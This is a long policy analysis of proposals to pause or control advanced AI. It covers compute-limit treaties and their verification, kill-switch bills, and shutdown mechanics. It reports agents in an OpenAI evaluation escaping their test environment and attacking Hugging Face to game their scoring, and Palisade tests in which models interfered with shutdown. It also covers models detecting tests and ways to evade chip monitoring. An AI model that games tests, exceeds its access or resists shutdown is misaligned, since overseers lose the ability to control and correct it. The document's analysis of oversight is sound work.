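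Both positions are defensible. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. The earlier period ran until October 2025, and AI may already have been helping by then. An outside judge could settle such questions, but under a voluntary policy the company settles them itself. Casar told reporters that letting firms rely on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry."

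A legislature could make these promises binding without writing new thresholds. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them change a framework as long as they publish the change and give reasons. A stronger law would require a regulator to approve any weakening before it took effect. Companies might respond by promising less in the first place, so the law would also have to set a minimum.

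### A narrower ban on self-improvement

Fortune reports that a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself, publicly endorsed the broad bill. But some organisations that share the sponsors' fears would not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without one.

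The British draft has met similar resistance. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security.

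Casar now favours something narrower too. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" to restrict recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

A definition would have to separate AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. Narayanan, the computer scientist who argues for strengthening institutions, suggests drawing the line between giving AI individual tasks and having it run the whole process as a closed loop. When AI does individual tasks, people still have to connect them, and he considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. People can lose that control in a closed loop, and he thinks such loops are arguably a better target for regulation than training compute or superintelligence.

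A skinny bill could borrow wording from ControlAI's draft, which would make it an offence to pursue AI research in which the AI largely sets the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A programmer who asks a model to write and test some code would not be breaking the law. The 26 per cent of Anthropic's research that AI completes under "high-level supervision" is harder to classify. It would be legal if the supervisor approves each stage, but a crime punishable by up to life in prison if the supervisor only reads a summary at the end.

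## Getting several countries to stop, and checking that they have

A national law binds only the developers its courts can reach. A country that pauses alone could lose its lead within months, and its companies would have a reason to move their training to wherever it was still legal. A joint pause solves this only if each government believes the others are complying. Governments therefore need limits that an outsider can check, enough access to check them, and a plan for dealing with anyone who cheats.

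*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, tries to supply all of this. The leaders of the institute, which is in Berkeley, California, have argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. That belief explains how strict the draft is, but governments could use many of the same measures to enforce a looser limit.

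### What the draft agreement would require

The draft limits training compute, as the Sanders-Casar bill does, but its main limit is ten times lower.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP on a new model | Nobody may do it |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Nobody may do it |
| More than 10^22 FLOP, up to those limits | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must first approve it in writing |
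| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |

The proposed limit on training would be below the 3×10^24 FLOP or so that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Companies could keep running the models they already had. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods get more out of the same computing power.

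Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a registered building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories so that new chips were registered immediately.

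The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries could join, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Joining would let them keep buying AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. This arrangement reflects who has power over AI, but countries such as India and France would have to accept limits set by two rivals. Taiwan is a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. The proposed solution is to copy the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

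The authors think the agreement would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at once, but they call their numbers guesses and say the political will does not exist. They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and give governments powers they could abuse.

The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. It warns that once models can do such work, an agreement would also have to control how people use existing models, which is much harder to check. This concern has become more serious since then, because a year later AI systems were completing about a quarter of Anthropic's internal research with only high-level supervision.

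### What the limits mean in hardware

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in a real training run it achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. In a day it performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5×10^19 operations.

A run of 10^24 FLOP then needs about 29,000 chip-days, which means 29,000 chips for one day or 1,000 chips for 29 days. If the work divides perfectly among the chips, the draft's limits correspond to these times:

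| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 chips | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Sixteen chips is the largest cluster that anyone could keep off the register, and it would need about five years to reach the main limit. The paper's estimate is two years, because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. Either period would put most people off. But the same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP within three weeks, so its owner could easily do training that needs approval without asking for it.

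A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in seven hours, so monthly visits would be useless there. Inspectors or instruments would have to monitor it continuously.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is harder to deal with. It would draw about 1.4 megawatts, as much as a modest factory might use, and the authors are unsure whether anyone could find one. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and one per cent of the lower figure would be enough for such a cluster.

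The low limit leaves a margin for error. A government that cheated to build something beyond today's frontier might need 10^26 FLOP or more, which would take 1,000 chips about eight years. 10,000 chips would take less than ten months, but the authors think intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size. The margin lasts only while training methods stay roughly as they are.

### Finding the chips

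The draft rates how useful each method would be to a foreign government looking for clusters of different sizes. The ratings are based on judgement rather than trials.

| Method | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Some use | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
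| Site inspection | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some use |
| Interviews and human sources | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Chip tracking is practical because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Their existing sales records would show where most chips went, but not where smugglers diverted them. The records also cover little of China's own chip industry, so foreign inspectors would need access to its factories.

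A chip could also report its own location. A server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. The draft estimated that a version secure against governments was still two to five years away.

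Site inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. Inspectors can expose a false entry in the register, but they can't find a data centre in a building that nobody suspects.

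The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, in which the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But both members of the Executive Council, China and the United States, must approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, has a better rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Convention. Governments may be reluctant to accuse each other so openly.

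The draft also allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Armed forces would probably insist on this, but a government planning to cheat would do so at one of these sites.

### Checking what the chips are running

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still distinguish forbidden training from permitted use. One method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. During large training runs, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow only slow connections between groups. A single group would need about seven and a half months to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this method needed only minor changes to existing equipment. But researchers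 are finding ways to train over slower connections. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to identify, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use.

Instead, the operator could log every job its chips run, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the log is accurate. With 10,000 chips, a data centre has 300,000 chip-days available in a month, and a forbidden run takes 29,000 of them. The operator would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the time to rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent. The reruns also require a data centre that both governments trust with secret code, and nobody has built one.

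A sealed processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips.

Most of these methods still need development, so an agreement signed now would depend on inspectors at the sites. If the inspectors cannot be sure that a site is complying, the draft requires its chips to be switched off. That would be effective but very disruptive, since the same chips run services that more than a billion people use.

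### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can already look for secret projects. Satellites can spot the substations and waste heat of a large data centre, and agencies can intercept messages or follow payments for chips. A government might hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, so one proposal is to visit smelters too. Agencies are much less likely to notice a small cluster in an ordinary building. They may also be unwilling to share evidence that could reveal their sources.

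Interviews are also possible today, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff. An interviewer can compare what engineers, suppliers and electricians say about a site. But well-prepared witnesses can lie, and an official from the witness's own government might be in the room. Scher suggests research into better lie detection but accepts that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

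Whistleblowers can reveal things satellites can't see, such as a project's purpose. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft offers no payment but would give informants and their families asylum. Governments could set this up quickly. The rating given to whistleblowing still looks optimistic for a cluster of 16 chips, because one or two loyal people could run it. As AI systems take over more of the research, even a large secret project will need fewer people who might talk.

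### Restricting research

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on compute alone would become less effective over time. It cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP model with one twenty-seventh of the compute. An unregistered cluster of 16 chips could then train such a model in about ten weeks instead of five years.

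The draft would restrict work that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, helps people train them across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. A technical committee would decide which restricted projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Researchers would need quick answers from the committee, because many improvements to a medical model would also improve a general one.

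Ideas are harder to monitor than chips. Scher, who also co-wrote the draft, cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Clusters that small fall below the draft's registration threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want more chips to test them.

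Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. The most promising relies on that need for chips. Inspectors would review the code for every large training run and reject any method that was not already known or clearly harmless. A secret laboratory might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it could not use the method in a registered data centre without showing it to inspectors. These reviews would not stop a government that also had a large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

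At companies that had declared themselves, an AI system could read code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could trick the system and that it was not working against them. They could also test new models for unexplained improvements, but models can increasingly detect tests. Scher regards both methods as useful evidence, but not proof.

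Probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher thinks criminal penalties might cut this research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but admits this is speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of improvement would take at least ten years. But copies of a capable model could replace many of the researchers who stopped. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask such models to do, on every cluster that can run them.

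Governments could start several of the 28 measures now, including interviews, whistleblower protections, and sworn statements from employees that their company is doing no forbidden work. Scher acknowledges that the more intrusive measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, could also help a government suppress political opponents or research it dislikes.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would need less of this surveillance because companies would publish their research. But publication suits a managed slowdown better than a halt, which should leave few new methods to publish.

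### When a government cheats

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows what inspection can achieve. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of weapons and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors had the right to keep checking for 13 years, and some of them waited outside former missile factories to weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The inspections worked partly because the permitted number was zero, so a single missile would have proved a violation. An AI agreement that leaves chips in use would be harder to check, because a legal chip looks exactly like one doing forbidden work. The missile treaty collapsed in 2019, long after inspections had ended, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

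In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but this did not stop the country from building nuclear weapons. When the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

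The draft discusses North Korea and includes terms meant to make leaving harder. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, surrender or disable its registered chips and its chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would refuse. The draft also mentions a stronger option, in which each country could permanently disable the other's chips remotely. This would be more convincing, but each country would have to trust that the other would not use the switch in an unrelated dispute, and that no hacker could reach it.

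Under the draft agreement, a government accused of a violation must first answer questions within five days, and may then face sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the data centre involved, and all members promise in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression. That threat might deter a small country, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would accept an air strike on its own territory. If one of them cheated, the likelier penalty is that the other would also resume development, which would restart the race. The agreement therefore depends heavily on detecting a violation early, while the two governments can still settle it.

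### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from agreeing to anything like this. During the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched a narrower proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses and behaviours, such as AI control of nuclear weapons or AI systems copying themselves without permission. Developers could still train models within those limits. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have reached no such agreement.

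The heads of the leading AI companies addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Altman called for international standards, quick incident reports and secure channels for sharing them. Meeting these requests would help inspectors but would not stop anyone from training a model. Both companies had released new models in the week or so before the meeting.

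The American government rejected global control of AI. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. At the Council the next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" and opposed any new global body.

China's position is less clear. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, warned against rival technological blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models. Two days later, during a visit to Washington, Xi took a more cautious tone than Trump and said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Promoting open models makes that control harder to guarantee, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, no inspector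 can find every copy or check how people use the model.

Britain is trying to find principles that many countries could accept. At the Security Council, its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal. More governments may be willing to sign it because it deals with how countries supervise AI and not how much they train, but it would not amount to a pause. The United States belongs to the G20, so Britain will also have to overcome the objections Kratsios raised.

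The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. On 20 September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Bessent kept controls on chip exports out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit, the two countries had agreed to set up the alert system and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and had planned a meeting for November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

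The White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which makes them sound more ambitious than they are. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls all AI "super intelligence". The Chinese version of the announcement says "AI". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

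An incident channel between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it in July. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have suspected an attack by the American government. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before such an incident. But the speed of the channel would depend on how quickly companies report to their governments. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise the agents as its own, so the American government would have had nothing to tell Chinese officials before then.

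The people who drafted the agreement also sketched six stages by which governments might build up to it and go beyond it. In the second stage, American and Chinese officials have secure channels, and each country notifies the other before it begins a very large training run. Verified limits on training come in the third stage, and the full agreement takes effect in the fourth. Notification would be a useful next step for the dialogue, because it would give each side a declaration to check against its own intelligence without requiring either to stop anything yet.

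## Shutting down a system already in use

A pause stops developers from training the next model but leaves existing ones running. If one of those begins to do harm, somebody has to switch it off. Politicians call the means of doing this a kill switch, though in practice it is not a single switch. A popular model runs as many copies on thousands of machines, often in other companies' data centers, and different people can stop different parts of it.

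### Degrees of shutdown

Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. A shutdown can end one task, end all inference, or remove the means of starting again.

| Step | Who can take it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a task | The user, or the company running the agent | Other agents, and any program this one left running elsewhere |
| Revoking an agent's credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems) | Whoever issued them | The agent itself, with any access it got by other means |
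| Withdrawing a model from customers | The developer, or a cloud company that resells access | The developer's own internal use |
| Stopping all inference | Every company that hosts the model | Nothing, until someone restarts it |
| Halting training | The developer | Every finished version |
| Deleting the weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Copies that nobody declared |
| Cutting power to a data centre | The building's operator or electricity supplier | Copies in other data centres |

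More drastic steps do not always protect people better. Cutting the power to a building stops the services of every other customer there, but copies of the model elsewhere keep running. Deleting every copy of the weights is the only step that nobody can undo, but investigators then can't rerun the model to find out why it misbehaved. When an agent is attacking someone, revoking its credentials is usually the best first step, because it works quickly and disturbs few other people. If the agent has stolen other credentials, the operator must also end its task.

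In July 2026 Hugging Face could shut the intruding agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and did not know whom to call. That will probably happen again, since a victim sees the damage before it learns whose agents are responsible.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Every step in the table depends on someone controlling the machines, the accounts or the files. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has downloaded it can run it without contacting the developer again, so the developer has no account to suspend and no way to send a stop signal.

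Deleting the original file only prevents new downloads from the developer's own page. A government could also order hosting sites to remove the model and cloud companies to refuse to run it. This would inconvenience many users, because big models need expensive hardware. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the terabyte model needs at least 13. But a cluster that small could stay off the register in the draft international agreement, and users can compress the weights to fit on even fewer chips.

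A legislator writing a shutdown rule has to say which copies it covers. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down only the copies they controlled. The governor vetoed it. Under a rule like that, the developer of an open model could comply by switching off its own servers while thousands of other copies kept running. A rule covering every copy would effectively ban publishing the weights of large models. It is more useful to decide before publication, when the developer can still withdraw the model. The developer can offer it through its own servers for some months and release the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong.

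### What the House kill-switch bill would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) noted that OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. But the bill's drafting date is 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Its drafters evidently did not have that incident in mind, which helps explain why the bill fits it awkwardly.

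The bill covers AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such systems and offer them to others, if they earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Each company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

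The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, and would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
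- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The bill also sets these deadlines and penalties:

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| The department issues its shutdown rules | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
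| A company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| A company under an order preserves the weights and records, warns users and confirms that it has complied | As soon as practicable |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force meanwhile |
| The Secretary replies | 5 days, after which silence counts as refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
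| Penalty for disobeying an order | Up to $20 million a day |
| Penalty for other violations | Up to $2 million a day |

Lieu's office described the bill as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but its triggers are much wider. Read literally, the bill treats ordinary reward hacking as a loss of control, because an agent that games a customer's software tests is pursuing an unintended goal. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have to report incidents every day, and the Secretary could use any of them as grounds for an order. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents count, but the bill lets the agency update only the definitions of covered companies and systems. Congress would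 have to narrow the list of incidents itself, perhaps by requiring serious harm or a credible risk of it.

The fines may also be too small to deter the biggest developers. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it might lose less by paying $20 million than by switching off its main product. The bill also lets the government ask a federal court for an order, which is a stronger remedy because executives who defy a court risk more than a fine.

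The bill does not specify when a shutdown order ends. A company could win a reversal from the Secretary or the court, but the bill lists no repairs that would entitle it to restart. The bill requires the company to keep the weights, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would have superintelligent systems destroyed. Keeping the weights is the better rule for an ordinary malfunction, provided somebody guards them.

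### Kennedy's company-held switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a lighter rule, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was open-ended and could cover search engines and medical software, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay.

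Kennedy's approach avoids giving a politician power over a company's product, but it would have made little difference in July. OpenAI could already have stopped its agents but failed to because the right people did not know what the agents were doing. The model mainly responsible was also not for sale. A shutdown switch held by the company helps only if the company monitors its systems and is willing to lose money by shutting them down.

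Neither bill was likely to pass this year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, reported in mid-September that senators of both parties expected nothing to advance. Kennedy himself told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the weeks after them. Lieu had wanted his bill passed this year, citing unauthorised hacks by advanced closed-weight models. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

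### Powers governments have already used

The European Union has the most direct power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power applies to models on the EU market, so it probably does not cover a research model that a company only tests internally. A recall would also do little about open weights, for the reasons above.

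Governments have more often used laws written for other purposes. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. Users adapted quickly, partly because ChatGPT was only four months old and few people had built their work around it.

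South Korea took a milder step in February 2025, when its privacy regulator had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended for about two months. People who already had the app could keep using it. The suspension also did not affect the weights of DeepSeek's main models, which the company had already published.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call quotes Anthropic as saying that the government had learned of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. People could then use the model to find software security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and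 Anthropic restored access to both models.

The shutdown was fast and effective, but it affected far more people than the government had targeted. The House bill would help by ensuring that companies can suspend particular accounts or uses. It would not have authorised the June order, however, because it requires an incident, and a way round the safeguards only creates the danger of one. To act on a warning like Amazon's, a government needs a separate power to impose temporary restrictions when it has evidence of a serious vulnerability.

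Companies also withdraw models for their own reasons. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The protests suggest that a regulator who withdraws a popular model will face pressure from the public as well as from the company.

### The House bill applied to the Hugging Face attack

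If the House bill and its rules had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would have qualified through its commercial products. The research model behind most of the attack had no customers, but the bill defines a covered system by its development cost, so the model would probably have counted if the computing power used to develop it was worth more than $100 million.

The exemption for testing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI said the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation", and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which these agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a plausible argument in court. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exemption once a system affects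 anything outside the test environment.

If the incident counted, loss of control was the strongest ground for an order. The agents were looking for information about how their test was scored, and nobody had intended them to attack another company to get it. Nobody has shown that the attack did $100 million of damage. Concealment is debatable, because the agents were trying to fool a scorer more than a safety monitor.

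| Date | What people knew | What someone could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access | OpenAI could have stopped the tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intruders | Hugging Face could, and did, cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack but could not name the source | The department could investigate, but had no company to send an order to |
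| 20 July | OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack | The department could order OpenAI to stop the model and keep its records, if OpenAI told it |
| 4 August | The 15 days for OpenAI's report run out | The department could order the same steps, more than two weeks later |

An order on 20 July would have come a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, OpenAI's staff had already begun halting the test runs. The order would still have been useful, because inspectors could have confirmed that the agents had stopped and that OpenAI was preserving the evidence. If OpenAI had used its full 15 days, the department might have received the report 22 days after Hugging Face closed the last access. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner than the bill would have required it to report to the department.

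The late-May sighting was the best chance to prevent the attack. If it counted as an incident, a report would have been due by about mid-June, weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI could again have said that it happened during testing.

The Secretary would also have had to decide what to do about GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents and was on the market. Shutting down the public product would have been hard to justify, since its protections made such attacks far less likely. An order to stop running the model internally without those protections would have matched the evidence better.

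### Do models accept being switched off?

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that capable models know people might switch them off, and that some have already tried to prevent it. The word "switch", however, suggests that a system cannot affect whether it is shut down.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran the best-known tests of whether models interfere with being shut down. A model worked through simple maths problems and received a warning that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it.

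Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that o3 interfered because it was unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told o3 that the shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering. This is good evidence that o3 was trying to complete its task and did not have a general drive to survive. But when Palisade later tested more models, several still interfered despite explicit instructions, one of them in up to 97 per cent of runs in one version of the test. In an emergency, such interference would be a problem for the operator whatever the model's reason for it.

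In early 2026 Palisade ran a similar test on a robot dog with a physical stop button. The language model controlling the robot interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. All these figures come from models several generations older than those on sale in December 2026, so a regulator would need to test each current model.

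Even a model that accepts shutdown in every test might also interfere in later use. If it accepts shutdown in all of *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of interference is about 3/*n*, or 3 per cent after 100 trials. Among 1,200 agents, the number on the message board in July, a 3 per cent rate means 36 might interfere. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without interference, and the result would apply outside the test only if the model behaved the same way there.

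It is safer to build a switch that works whether or not the model cooperates. Staff should be able to cut off computing power and revoke credentials using a system that no agent can reach. OpenAI's agents moved through its research network for days, so they could have reached a switch on that network.

### False alarms, dependent services and misuse

A switch that is easy to trip will cause needless shutdowns. If monitoring software checks 10 million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, it raises 100 false alarms daily. Shutting down the whole model each time would make the model useless, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Someone who wanted to harm a company could also provoke its model into misbehaving and then report the misbehavior. The response should therefore match the evidence. Software can pause one suspicious agent automatically, since a mistake does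 little harm, but a person should look at the records before stopping a model for everyone.

The House bill would require the department, when writing the rules, to consider a graduated system in which a company first slows the model or disables one of its abilities, then suspends the model, and shuts it down only if necessary. The department could still decide not to require such a system.

Paul's question about prescription software is fair, because the bill's revenue threshold would spare doctors from building switches but not from losing a service that runs on somebody else's model. The bill would have the department consider moving such services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is usually the quickest replacement, though it may share the fault that caused the shutdown. A hospital or power company should therefore also be able to work for a while without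 any AI, or with another developer's model.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can do damage too, for example if it has deleted the old copy of a file but not yet saved the new one. When there is time, the operator can stop giving agents new tasks, let them finish or undo the current step, and then shut them down. During an attack, the operator has to stop them immediately and accept some broken files.

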